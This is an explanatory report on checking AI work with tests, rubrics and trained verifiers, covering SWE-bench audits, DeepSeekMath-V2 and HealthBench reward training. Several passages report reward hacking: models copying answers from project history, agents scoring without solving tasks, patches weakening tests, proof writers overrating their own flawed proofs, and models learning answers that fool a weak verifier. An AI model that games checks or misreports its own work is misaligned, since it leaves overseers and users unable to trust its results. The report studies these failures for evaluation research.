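Scale AI chose to repair the benchmark, and contracted engineers to review and fix the tasks for *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), released in September. Scale Labs accepts that benchmarks built from public GitHub issues have real limitations, but treats this as a reason to keep revising them. It also calls the new version "harder to game". The Decoder reports that the analytics firm Artificial Analysis dropped the old version in June because some models had copied the correct solution from a project's history. A team at the University of California, Berkeley, showed more generally that agents can score highly on benchmarks without solving the tasks, as Buntz reports in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (2026).

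In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) wants every leaderboard to publish an audit trail that includes audit results, the hidden requirements that the tests assume, checks for leaked answers, and a second score on any cleaner subset of the tasks. This seems a modest request, given that two widely used benchmarks in a row turned out to have many broken tasks.

### Tests that accept bad patches

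Starting from the problems a model fails is a good way to find tests that reject correct work, but it tends to miss tests that accept incorrect work, because those cases look like successes and nobody has a reason to investigate them. The audit of SWE-Bench Pro did cover tests that let incomplete fixes through. The agents identified this as the problem in 4.1% of tasks and the engineers in 9.4%, their largest disagreement on any type of flaw.

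The rate may be much higher in the collections that developers use for training. Snowflake's *Arctic-SWE* audited three public collections and found that nearly a third of the tasks accept a wrong patch. When Snowflake removed these tasks or strengthened their tests, the trained models did better on tasks they had not seen.

A patch that behaves correctly may still not be one that a project would want. The research organisation METR has compared test results with human review in two studies. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, and its patches passed the original programmers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff reviewed 15 of the patches in detail and judged that none was ready to merge.

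Only 4 of those 15 had passed the tests. All 4 lacked adequate tests of their own, 3 had poor documentation, 3 had formatting or similar problems, and 1 got the core function wrong despite passing. The reviewers estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to make one of the 4 acceptable, about a third of the time the original programmers had spent on these tasks. Starting from such a patch would therefore save useful time, though the estimates are rough and 4 patches is a very small sample.

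The second study, METR (2026), was larger and used real maintainers. Four maintainers from the scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches for SWE-bench Verified problems, produced by five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged, and they weren't told which patches were human-written.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches. Either they disagree with one another about what is good enough, or standards have changed since the patches were merged. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%. On this scale, the models still scored an average of 24 percentage points lower than they did on the tests. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half the patches that passed the tests, so retrying until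 the tests pass will not close this gap.

Some objections were about code quality, such as when a patch was needlessly long or ignored the project's conventions. In more serious cases, the patch broke other code or didn't fix the bug. Claude 4 Opus had barely more acceptable patches than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more that failed only on code quality. Claude 4.5 Sonnet then improved mainly on code quality. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than the Anthropic models'.

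The gap greatly changes estimates of what agents can do. Claude 4.5 Sonnet had an even chance of passing the tests on a task that takes a person about 50 minutes, but it had an even chance of satisfying the maintainers only on a task that takes about 8 minutes. METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. Each had one attempt and no reviewer's comments, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after review, and METR expects that better instructions would remove many of the faults. Newer models may also do better.

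The maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a wrongly rejected patch for only one issue. That is surprisingly few next to OpenAI's 59.4%, but the two figures measure different things. OpenAI looked for tests that could reject a correct patch, on problems chosen because a model kept failing them. METR checked whether the tests had wrongly rejected particular patches, so an unfair test didn't count if the patch was bad anyway. METR's sample was also small and not random.

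FrontierCode 2.0, a newer benchmark that the company Cognition released in October 2026, has 132 tasks from real open-source projects. According to IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, maintainers score each patch by whether they would merge it, and a patch that fails any essential check gets zero. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 25.7%. The tasks differ from those in SWE-bench, so the stricter standard may explain only part of the low score.

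### A checklist written from the code

Having maintainers read every patch is too slow when an agent produces 16 per problem. Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI tried to automate part of the review with a method called Agentic Rubrics. Before seeing any patch, an agent searches the project for the relevant files and reads the code around the bug, much as a reviewer would. It then writes a list of criteria under four headings: whether the patch changes the right code and little else, does what the issue asks, avoids cheating (for instance, by weakening tests), and is likely to run correctly.

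Each criterion has a weight from 1 to 3. A second model reads the patch without running it and marks each criterion 1 if the patch meets it and 0 if not. The score is

*S* = Σ *w*ᵢ*s*ᵢ / Σ *w*ᵢ,

where *w*ᵢ is the weight of a criterion and *s*ᵢ its mark. If a patch meets criteria with weights 3 and 1 but misses one with weight 2, it scores 4/6, or 0.67.

To test the method, Raghavendra and colleagues had two small models each write 16 patches for every problem in SWE-bench Verified. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the rubrics, and GPT-5 used them to score the patches. The researchers then selected the patch with the highest score and ran the hidden tests to check whether it was correct. The table gives the percentage of problems solved with different ways of choosing the patch.

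| How the patch is chosen | Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 39.6% | 22.6% |
| By tests that an agent wrote | 49.0% | 33.6% |
| By a model's direct verdict on each patch | 50.2% | 37.1% |
| By Agentic Rubrics | 54.2% | 40.6% |
| By the hidden tests themselves | 65.6% | 51.4% |

The last row shows the best possible score, which is below 100% because some problems had no correct patch among the 16. For the stronger model, choosing by rubric scored 14.6 points higher than choosing at random, out of a possible gain of 26. Rubrics cost about $0.29 per problem, compared with $0.52 for generated tests, including grading all 16 patches.

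Rubric scores and hidden tests mostly agreed. For patches from Qwen3-32B, the ROC-AUC was 0.886, which means that a randomly chosen patch that passes the tests has an 88.6% chance of scoring higher on the rubric than a randomly chosen patch that fails them. If rubric scores were unrelated to the tests, the chance would be 50%.

In one case, the hidden tests and the rubric gave different results for a model's patch to Matplotlib, a library for drawing charts. Matplotlib crashed when a user placed a small chart inside a larger one and saved the picture with its margins trimmed, because an object needed for drawing was missing. The patch returned a box of zero size whenever the object was missing. This stopped the crash and passed the hidden tests, but the trimming step now ignored the small chart, so the saved picture could come out wrong. The patch failed the rubric's criterion that the small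 chart keep its correct position and size.

To find out how often such objections were sound, Raghavendra and colleagues examined patches that passed the tests but scored below 0.7. GPT-5 classed 54% of the failed criteria as useful, most often because the patch had missed the underlying cause or an unusual case. It classed the other 46% as unhelpful, for example because they required one particular solution when several would work. The split is only a rough guide, because it reflects a model's opinions of another model's criteria on a sample of 100 problems. But if about half the objections are sound, the 54.2% in the table understates the value of the rubrics, because the experiment can count a rubric's correct rejection of a patch that passes inadequate tests as a mistake.

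Access to the project made the rubrics better, but it may also explain some of the bad criteria. With access, the model wrote an item requiring a method called `visit_Compare` in a particular class, where without access it had written only that the patch should target the code "handling relational operators". The specific item is much easier to mark, and using rubrics written without access lowered the share of problems solved by 4.0 points for Qwen3-32B and 1.4 for Qwen3-Coder. But a correct patch might not use a method of that name, and the rubric would then wrongly mark it down, which is the same error as in the test that imported `get_annotation`.

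Rubrics also can't replace running the code, because the model that applies them only predicts what a patch will do. The researchers chose better patches by combining rubric scores with the results of agent-written tests than by using either alone. They have not yet used the rubrics as a reward in training, where reward hacking would be a risk.

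## Proofs in ordinary language: DeepSeekMath-V2 and its trained verifier

Most mathematicians still write their proofs in prose mixed with formulas. Whether such a proof has a gap is a matter of fact, but no program can find the gap by fixed rules, as Lean's kernel can for a formal proof. A person or a trained model has to read it. In November 2025 the Chinese AI company DeepSeek published *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), which describes a method for training a model to check prose proofs and then using it to train a model that writes them.

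### Right answers from wrong proofs

The usual way to train a model in mathematics is to reward it when its final answer matches the answer key. But a pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both sixes gets the right answer, 1/4. The same method gives 1/2 for 26/64, which is really 13/32. A reward for the final answer would encourage the pupil to keep crossing out sixes. Many problems also have no final answer to check, because the task is to prove a given statement.

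Shao and colleagues found that models trained on final answers still often write invalid proofs. These models are also poor at checking proofs and often accept ones with obvious flaws, so a repair loop built on such a model would stop too early.

### Training a verifier and checking its complaints

DeepSeek collected 17,503 problems from mathematics contests. One of its existing models wrote proofs and revised them over several rounds, and mathematicians scored a random sample of the proofs. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a generally sound proof with minor errors or missing details got 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error or serious gap got 0. A proof that relied on a published result without proving it could not get 1. This rule suits contests, but most research papers could not get 1 under it because they cite published results without proving them again.

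The verifier sees the problem, the proof and the scoring rules, but no model solution. It has to list the faults it finds and then give a score. Its first training reward was

*R*format × *R*score, where *R*score = 1 − |*s*′ − *s*|.

Here *s* is the expert's score, *s*′ is the verifier's, and *R*format is 1 if the output has the required form and 0 otherwise. If the expert gives 0 and the verifier gives 0.5, the reward is 0.5.

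A verifier can earn the full reward without finding the real error in a proof. Suppose a proof deserves a score of 0 because of a sign error in its third step. A verifier that misses the sign error, wrongly reports a division by zero in the fifth step and gives a score of 0 still gets the full reward. A writer that relied on this report would try to fix a step that was already correct.

DeepSeek closed the loophole with a second model, the meta-verifier, which checks the verifier's report. Experts scored a set of reports by whether the faults in them were real and justified the score, and the meta-verifier learned to predict those marks. The verifier's reward then became

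*R*V = *R*format × *R*score × *R*meta,

where *R*meta is the meta-verifier's mark for the report. The invented division by zero now gets an *R*meta of 0, so the whole reward is 0.

With this change, the average quality of the reports, as rated by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores stayed as accurate as before. The gain may be smaller than it looks, because DeepSeek had trained the verifier to raise the meta-verifier's ratings.

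A separate experiment offers some support. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a verifier on expert annotations, once with a reward for the verdict alone and once with a reward that also covered the reasons. The first version rejected 67.3% of flawed proofs and the second 72.1%, while both accepted about 66% of valid ones. The test used only 94 proofs, so the two versions differed on only a few of them.

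### A reward for admitting faults

The trained verifier can score a proof writer's work, and that score can serve as the writer's reward. DeepSeek also wanted the writer to find its own mistakes. But when the researchers asked it to write and assess a proof in one response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws.

They therefore made the writer add a self-assessment to every proof, in the same format as the verifier's report and with its own score *s*′. The verifier scores the proof (*s*) and also marks the quality of the self-assessment (*R*meta). The writer's reward is

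*R* = *R*format × (0.76 × *s* + 0.24 × *R*Z), where *R*Z = (1 − |*s*′ − *s*|) × *R*meta.

For example, the verifier gives 0.5 to a proof with a minor gap. If the writer describes the gap accurately and also scores the proof 0.5, its reward is 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.24 × 1 × 1 = 0.62. If it misses the gap and scores the proof 1, and its self-assessment is marked 0, its reward is 0.38. The table shows other cases, with *R*meta set to 1 where the two scores match and 0 where they don't.

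| Verifier's score for the proof | Writer's score for itself | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.38 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

A failed proof earns 0.24 if the writer correctly rates it as failed, far less than any correct proof earns. The writer therefore earns the most by finding and fixing its mistakes before submitting the proof.

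The formula is less good at teaching the writer to express doubt. Suppose a proof has a 60% chance of being perfect and a 40% chance of being worthless. Leaving *R*meta aside, a self-score of 1 earns 60% of the self-assessment reward on average, a score of 0.5 earns 50%, and a score of 0 earns 40%, so the writer does best by claiming full marks whenever the proof is more likely right than wrong. That is a low bar for stopping a repair loop, and DeepSeek used a much stricter one in its hardest tests.

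### Labelling new proofs without experts

As the writer improves, its mistakes get harder to spot, and the verifier needs new examples to keep up. Paying experts to score them all would be slow. DeepSeek automated the work in three steps:

1. The verifier analyses each new proof many times.
2. Whenever an analysis reports a fault, the meta-verifier assesses that report several times, and the report counts as valid if most of the assessments confirm it.
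3. If enough valid reports agree on the lowest score given, the proof gets that score. If no report of a fault holds up, the proof gets 1. Unclear cases go to experts or are thrown out.

The procedure relies on the observations that one analysis may catch a flaw another misses, and that confirming a reported flaw is easier than finding it. In the last two rounds of training, the procedure's labels replaced human ones entirely. Shao and colleagues report that the procedure's labels agreed well with experts' judgements.

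### Contest results

The simplest way to use the finished model is to have it write a proof, score it, and try again using its previous attempt, until it gives a proof full marks or runs out of attempts. Shao and colleagues tried this on 31 problems shortlisted for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, with up to eight attempts per sequence. Average scores rose substantially with more attempts. When they ran 32 such sequences per problem, the proof that the model itself had scored highest did much better than the average one. Their own verifier scored all these proofs, so the results mainly show that the model had learned to write proofs that this verifier scores highly.

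The contest results are better evidence, because human experts marked the final proofs. For each contest problem, the model began with 64 proofs and analysed each one 64 times. In every round it took the 64 best proofs, paired each with eight analyses of it, preferably ones that had found faults, and wrote a revised proof for each pair, which made 512 new proofs. The search ran for up to 16 rounds and ended early if a proof passed all 64 analyses.

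The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. It also reached gold level on the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. Its proofs of the problems it fully solved passed all 64 checks. When it didn't fully solve a problem, it usually identified the real faults in its own proof.

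Shao and colleagues don't report how a writer trained without the self-assessment reward would have done, so it is unclear how much of this success comes from that reward and how much from the very large search. Revision can also work without special training. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) cites Huang and Yang's loop of checking and revising, which also solved five of the six olympiad problems using ordinary commercial models.

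### What learned verifiers miss

In 2025, good models were already close to human markers at judging whether a contest proof is right or wrong. In *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), two human markers agreed on 90.4% of the proofs they both judged. GPT-5 matched the human verdict on 89.3% of a test set of 292 proofs, and taking a vote over several attempts raised this to 90.8%.

Giving the right number of marks is harder. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in 48 solutions to olympiad problems, each marked out of 7. They measured agreement with a version of kappa that penalises each disagreement by the square of its size. Two experts reached 0.76. No model in the main comparison reached 0.70, even with a reference solution and a marking scheme. With neither, as when checking a new result, the best model reached 0.53.

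AI judges clearly tend to pass too many proofs in more advanced mathematics. In *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026), 48 experts spent over 1,000 hours marking AI-written proofs of 272 university-level problems. The best of seven judge models, GPT-5.2 Pro, passed 38% of the proofs that the experts had failed, and the worst, Llama 4 Maverick, passed 75%. Llama and one other model also gave slightly higher marks to proofs with more mathematical typesetting. The judges were too generous in combinatorics, but in complex analysis several were harsher than the experts, who accepted proofs that skipped routine steps. A stricter rubric hardly changed GPT-5.2 Pro's agreement with the experts.

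Kong and colleagues tested later models on 888 proofs, selected partly because they were hard for an earlier verifier to judge. GPT-5.5 at its highest effort setting accepted 27% of the flawed proofs and rejected 21% of the valid ones. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 62% of the flawed proofs but rejected hardly any valid ones. Stronger models have come out since and may do better.

The study also shows why it matters to check a verifier's reasons. GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of the flawed proofs, but its explanation also agreed with the experts' analysis for only 55.1% of them. About a quarter of its correct rejections came with a wrong or incomplete explanation. Such explanations would do no harm if the verifier only filtered proofs, but in a repair loop they could send the writer to the wrong step.

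Of the 112 flawed proofs that GPT-5.5 accepted, 74 contained faulty reasoning, such as a circular argument or an unjustified leap, and 25 had a structural fault, such as an unfinished argument. An olympiad proof that Barkallah and colleagues examined makes a typical leap. It shows that a set cannot contain both a number *d* and its negative −*d*. A later lemma uses this as if it meant that all non-zero numbers in the set have the same sign. But the set {1, −2} meets the first condition and not the second. Each passage looks fine alone, so a reader has to compare the two to notice the problem.

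Their method makes that comparison easier. A model rewrites the proof as small blocks, each with its assumptions, its conclusion and the argument between them, and then checks the blocks one at a time. The method borrows this structure from formal proofs but keeps ordinary language. On 16 proofs of research problems, in which referees had found 24 errors, a single run of this method found 66% of them, compared with 54% for a model that read the whole proof. About three quarters of the problems that either method reported were real.

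Those 16 proofs came from *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), which tested AI on ten unpublished research problems. Expert referees often found the AI proofs meticulous in the routine parts but cursory at the hardest step, sometimes with only a reference to "standard arguments" or to a paper that didn't contain the claimed result. Proofs like these will easily mislead a verifier that gives credit for careful-looking detail.

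False acceptances matter even more when good proofs are rare. Google DeepMind used a model to screen attempts at 700 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős before experts looked at the attempts. *LeanMarathon* (2026) notes that only 6.5% of 200 candidate solutions marked right or wrong were "meaningfully correct". *From Solvers to Research* (2026) counts 13 problems that the project dealt with, eight of them by finding a solution already in the literature.

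### Do the writer and verifier share blind spots?

DeepSeek starts each new writer from the verifier's weights, and in the contest tests a single model both wrote and checked the proofs. If the model cannot recognise some kind of error, it may write proofs that contain that error and then accept them. The automatic labels could make this worse, because a proof gets a label of 1 when no reported fault is confirmed, and the next verifier learns from that label.

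The self-assessment reward pushes in the same direction, because it rewards agreement with the verifier and so rewards honesty only when the verifier is right. Suppose the proof in the second row of the reward table has a fatal error that the verifier missed. A writer that reports the error gets 0.76, while one that gives itself full marks gets 1.

DeepSeek addresses this by running more checks, which helps with errors that each check has some chance of catching, but not with errors that every check misses. Kong and colleagues' figures give an idea of how common such errors are. Their trained verifier accepted 23% of flawed proofs in a single check, and 15% passed all eight checks, so most of the errors that got past one check also got past the other seven. If the checks were independent, fewer than one in 100,000 flawed proofs would have passed all eight. Repetition was still worthwhile,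 because the share of valid proofs accepted fell only from 81.4% to 79.4%.

*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) explains this pattern by giving each wrong answer its own probability of being accepted. Repeated checks quickly remove answers with a low probability but rarely remove those with a probability close to 1. The paper concludes that a verifier has to be tested on the errors its own writer makes, since it may do very well on random errors but badly on those. On the research proofs from First Proof, Barkallah and colleagues found that repeating the whole-proof check added almost nothing, while repeating the block-by-block check raised the share of errors found from 66% to 71%.

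None of this proves that the trouble comes from using the same model twice, because different models may miss the same errors. The direct evidence is mixed. In *The Open Proof Corpus*, all but one of the models were worse at judging their own proofs than other models' proofs. *QED* (2026) reports the same trouble in a proof-writing system. One model first wrote and checked the proofs, in separate sessions, and it passed too many flawed ones, so the developers made the checking more independent. *Verification Mirage* (2026) found the same tendency in models answering questions about medical images.

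By contrast, Gonzalez and colleagues found almost no favouritism between models of the same family after adjusting for proof quality and each judge's strictness. The estimated effect ranged from −0.014 to +0.033 on a scale from 0 to 1. But they measured average marks across good and bad proofs, so a judge that appeared fair could still overlook the errors it tends to make itself.

Human experts marked the contest proofs and confirmed the ones that had passed all 64 checks, which is the best evidence for DeepSeek's method. Shared blind spots therefore did not ruin the method at contest level. For research proofs, it seems wise to add some information from outside the loop. *LeanPRM* (2026) does this by using Lean to label the steps of 10,634 prose proofs and training verifiers on the labels. These verifiers beat verifiers trained on a well-known set of human labels on four of five benchmarks.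 Part of the gain may come simply from training on proofs, since the human labels cover a different kind of material. Once trained, the verifiers can check prose proofs without Lean.

### Why mathematics is a favourable case

All of these methods need experts whose verdicts are worth copying, and mathematics has such experts. If two markers each pass 36% of proofs, the share that were correct in *The Open Proof Corpus*'s test set, then 90.4% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.79, compared with 0.52 for the two editors judging memos in the opening example.

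A fault in a proof also occurs at a particular step, so one grader can point to that step and a second can check whether it follows without judging the whole proof. This makes the meta-verifier possible. In Kong and colleagues' study, a fairly weak model that could see human experts' analysis agreed with the experts 96.7% of the time when judging other models' reports, although it was one of the worst at judging proofs by itself.

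Experts agree less about how serious a fault is. Ospanov and colleagues' markers gave the same mark to only 58% of the solutions, though their marks were within one point on 85%. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that in the first round of First Proof, a majority of the assessors, but not necessarily all, accepted six solutions by Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia. By the second round, some referees were asking how to tell minor revisions from major ones. The organisers told them to call a gap minor if they would trust a competent mathematician to fix it without checking the result.

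## Medical answers: doctors' checklists as a test and as a training reward

A medical answer can be entirely true and still harm the person who asked, for instance by leaving out the symptom that should send them to hospital. A verifier therefore has to check for omissions as well as false statements. One way to do this is to have doctors list, for each question, what an answer should include and which errors it should avoid.

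### Doctors' criteria for 5,000 conversations

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, contains 5,000 realistic health conversations. Each ends with a user message that the model under test has to answer. *Dissecting HealthBench* counts 4,248 conversations in English and the rest in 31 other languages. Physicians wrote a separate rubric for every conversation, about 48,000 criteria in total, and each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points.

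In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) give two examples of criteria. A reply earns 7 points if it says that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, and loses 8 if it recommends doubling the dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed dose. The median question in their sample had 12 criteria, and about 30% of all criteria described something to avoid. The language model GPT-4.1 grades each reply by identifying which criteria the reply meets. The score is the sum of the points for those criteria, divided by the most points a reply could earn.

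Agnoli and colleagues used the rubrics to test Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear above search results. In September 2026 they put 3,611 of the questions to Google. The overviews earned 38.2% of the available points. They scored much higher on accuracy (54.2%) than on completeness (21.6%), which is unsurprising given that they averaged 283 words. More worryingly, when the doctors had anticipated a specific false or harmful claim, 22.2% of the overviews made it.

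A criterion that is right in one country can be wrong in another. In *JHealthBench-L*, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) adapted 79 of the conversations for Japan. A rubric that was only translated might still require a foreign emergency number or a drug that Japanese pharmacies don't sell. The researchers graded the answers of 18 models with both the translated and the adapted versions. The verdict changed on 17.7% of the modified criteria, compared with 7.3% when they repeated the same grading. The ranking of the models stayed roughly the same, but these errors matter in a repair loop or in training, where the agent acts on individual verdicts.

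### How well a model's grading matches a doctor's

Researchers usually measure this with macro-F1. For the verdict "met", F1 is

F1 = 2*TP* / (2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*),

where *TP* is the number of criteria the grader correctly marks as met, *FP* the number it wrongly marks as met, and *FN* the number it wrongly marks as unmet. The same formula gives an F1 for "unmet", and macro-F1 is the average of the two. Suppose 70 of 100 criteria are met and a grader marks all 100 as met. It is right 70% of the time, but its F1 is 0.82 for "met" and 0 for "unmet", so its macro-F1 is only 0.41.

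Agnoli and colleagues reproduced a result that OpenAI had published with the benchmark, using 3,000 examples that physicians had graded. GPT-4.1 scored 0.707 for agreement with the physicians, compared with 0.681 among the physicians themselves. A good model therefore seems to agree with a doctor about as well as another doctor does.

That is a modest standard, because doctors often disagree. In the Japanese cases of Hisada and colleagues, two physicians gave the same verdict on 75.6% of 911 criteria, for a kappa of 0.51. This is close to the 0.52 reached by the two invented editors who judged whole memos in the opening example. Doctors evidently still disagree a good deal when a judgement is split into a dozen narrow questions, such as whether an answer mentions a particular warning sign.

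### Turning a rubric into a reward

A rubric that can score answers can also supply the reward in training. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried this at Scale AI, the data company behind SWE-Bench Pro, in *Rubrics as Rewards*. Having experts write criteria for every training question would have been too expensive, so GPT-4o wrote them for about 20,000 medical questions and o3-mini for about as many science questions. For each question, the model turned a reference answer into a list of criteria, 7.5 on average, each labeled Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall.

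One question is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. In the reference answer, a full correction is 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 milliequivalents, but the recommended starting dose is about 150, because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. The rubric has two Essential criteria: using the formula and recommending about 150. Three Important criteria cover the reason for a partial correction, the steps of the calculation and the patient's data. The rubric also has one Optional criterion and one Pitfall.

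Gunjal and colleagues tried two ways of combining the criteria. In explicit aggregation, a judge model marks each criterion separately, and the reward is the weighted share that the answer meets. The weights are 1.0 for Essential, 0.7 for Important, 0.3 for Optional and 0.9 for Pitfall, and the criteria for the bicarbonate question have a total weight of 5.3. An answer that applies the formula correctly to the patient's data but then recommends all 780 at once meets one Essential and one Important criterion. It earns 1.7/5.3, or 0.32, which is high for an answer that recommends a dangerous dose. In implicit aggregation, the judge sees all the criteria with their labels and gives the answer a single mark from 1 to 10, which could be a 1 in this case.

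Explicit aggregation also depends on careful wording. Meeting a Pitfall criterion adds to the reward, so the criterion has to describe good behaviour, such as avoiding misinformation. The Pitfall criterion for the bicarbonate question, however, begins "Does not mention the risks". If it was used in training as printed, a judge applying it literally would have credited answers for leaving the risks out.

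In training, the small model Qwen2.5-7B wrote 16 answers to each question, and GPT-4o-mini judged them. The training method reinforces answers that score above the average of the 16. Implicit aggregation gave the best results overall. The model trained with it scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, in relative terms, than one trained on a plain mark out of ten, and up to 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test.

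The 31% may be inflated, because GPT-4o-mini also scored the HealthBench answers, and the model may partly have learned to write answers that GPT-4o-mini overrates. GPQA-Diamond has an answer key, so its 7% doesn't have this problem.

In a separate experiment, Gunjal and colleagues trained on 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested on another 1,000. This let them compare model-written criteria with the doctors' own.

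| What the reward was based on | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| A plain mark | 23.9% |
| A mark given with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written criteria, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Model-written criteria, from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Doctors' criteria | 34.8% |

Showing the judge a reference answer gained 7.8 points over asking for a mark without one, and turning that answer into criteria gained another 4.2. Most of the benefit therefore came from telling the judge what a good answer contains rather than from the checklist format. The doctors' criteria did no better than those a model derived from a reference answer.

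The score was 37.2% with or without the Pitfall criteria. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that useful ones are hard for a model to write because it has to predict which mistakes another model will make.

### A full score with a new mistake

A later paper from Scale AI examines what goes wrong when a model trains on such rewards for a long time. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define the reward as

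*R* = [Σ₊ *w*ₖ*g*ₖ + Σ₋ |*w*ₖ|(1 − *g*ₖ)] / Σ |*w*ₖ|.

Here *w*ₖ is the weight of criterion *k*, and *g*ₖ is 1 if the verifier finds that the criterion holds and 0 if not. Σ₊ sums over the criteria with positive weights, which describe good things, and Σ₋ over those with negative weights, which describe bad things. An answer therefore earns points for each good thing it does and each bad thing it avoids.

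Suppose a parent asks about a child's cold, and the rubric has four criteria:

- The answer explains that antibiotics do not work against viruses (weight 5).
- It names two signs that the child needs a doctor (3).
- It uses plain language (2).
- It recommends aspirin, which can be dangerous for children with viral infections (−4).

An answer that misses only the warning signs earns 5 + 0 + 2 + 4 = 11 of 14 points, or 0.79. Suppose the model adds a sentence telling the parent to see a doctor if the child has trouble breathing or a temperature above 38°C, "which proves that the infection is bacterial". This names two warning signs, so the score rises to 14/14, or 1. But viruses cause fevers too, and the parent may now ask for antibiotics that won't help. No criterion covers the false claim about fever, so the mistake doesn't lower the score, and training will make answers like this one more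 likely.

HealthBench's formula divides by only the positive points and would give the two versions 7/10 and 10/10, so it has the same loophole. The formulas differ more for an empty answer, which gets 0 on HealthBench but 4/14, or 0.29, as a training reward because it doesn't recommend aspirin. This quirk didn't affect Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, because all the weights in their training data were positive. Those rubrics phrase prohibitions as goals, such as not fabricating any eligibility criteria.

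### Training against a weak and a strong verifier

A model's reward can rise without its answers improving if the verifier misapplies the rubric, or if the rubric leaves out something important. Mahmoud and colleagues designed their experiment to separate these causes.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical questions and, separately, on 19,806 science questions, using model-written rubrics from a public collection. In each subject, GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward in one run and GPT-OSS-120B in the other. The four runs were otherwise identical. GPT-4o-mini is the weaker verifier, but developers often use it because it costs much less to run.

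Three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, served as reference judges. They applied the same rubrics to the same answers but did not affect the training. Every 25 training steps, the model answered 300 test questions, and the researchers identified criteria that the training verifier now credited but had not credited at the previous check. They then calculated the share of these new credits, by weight, that all three reference judges rejected.

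| Subject | Training verifier | Agreement with reference judges before training | New credits that all three rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 39%, rising to 65% |
| Medicine | GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | GPT-4o-mini | 75.8% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| Science | GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Before a model was trained against it, the verifier, GPT-4o-mini, wrongly credited only about 10% of the medical criteria, measured against the majority view of the reference judges. By the end of training, roughly two thirds of the new credits it gave were wrong. A verifier's error rate on ordinary answers is therefore a poor guide to its error rate on answers from a model trained against it.

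Part of the rise may occur because real improvements become rare once the model meets most of the criteria it can meet, so the verifier's mistakes make up more of the new credits. False acceptances dominated the hard tasks in the earlier retry example for the same reason. But the answers also got worse. The medical model trained with GPT-4o-mini improved on HealthBench from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, while its training reward kept rising. With GPT-OSS-120B, the model reached 0.319 at step 350 and stayed close to that.

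Larger models had the same problem. When the researchers repeated the medical run with GPT-4o-mini on models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the share of rejected credits again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points. All the models tested are still small by current standards. The researchers also had the resources for only one run per setting, so chance may have affected the exact figures.

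The reference judges are also models. On about 3,200 medical verdicts from human experts, they reached a macro-F1 between 0.797 and 0.809, compared with 0.763 for GPT-4o-mini, which supports treating them as the better judges. But GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.802, in the same range as the reference judges, so when they reject a credit it gave, it isn't clear which is right. The 15% to 21% in the table may therefore overstate its mistakes. Requiring all three judges to reject a credit lowers the figure, because it leaves out credits that only one or two rejected.

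### Three recurring grading errors

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 wrong credits from the four runs and had GPT-5.4 describe what went wrong in each. The errors fell into three groups of similar size. One real criterion can illustrate all three. It requires the answer to say that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy, which dilutes the blood.

In 36.0% of cases, the verifier gave full credit when the answer met only part of a criterion. For example, an answer might say that plasma increases more than red cells but not mention the dilution. The verifier's prompt explicitly requires every part to be met, so explicit instructions are not enough to prevent this error.

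In another 34.6%, the verifier gave credit for something that the answer implied or that the verifier could infer. For example, an answer might state that mild anaemia is common in pregnancy without explaining why, and the verifier might fill in the reason from its own knowledge.

In the remaining 29.4%, the verifier accepted a related claim or a mention of the right topic. The statement that the body makes more blood during pregnancy is true and on topic, but it doesn't make the comparison the criterion requires.

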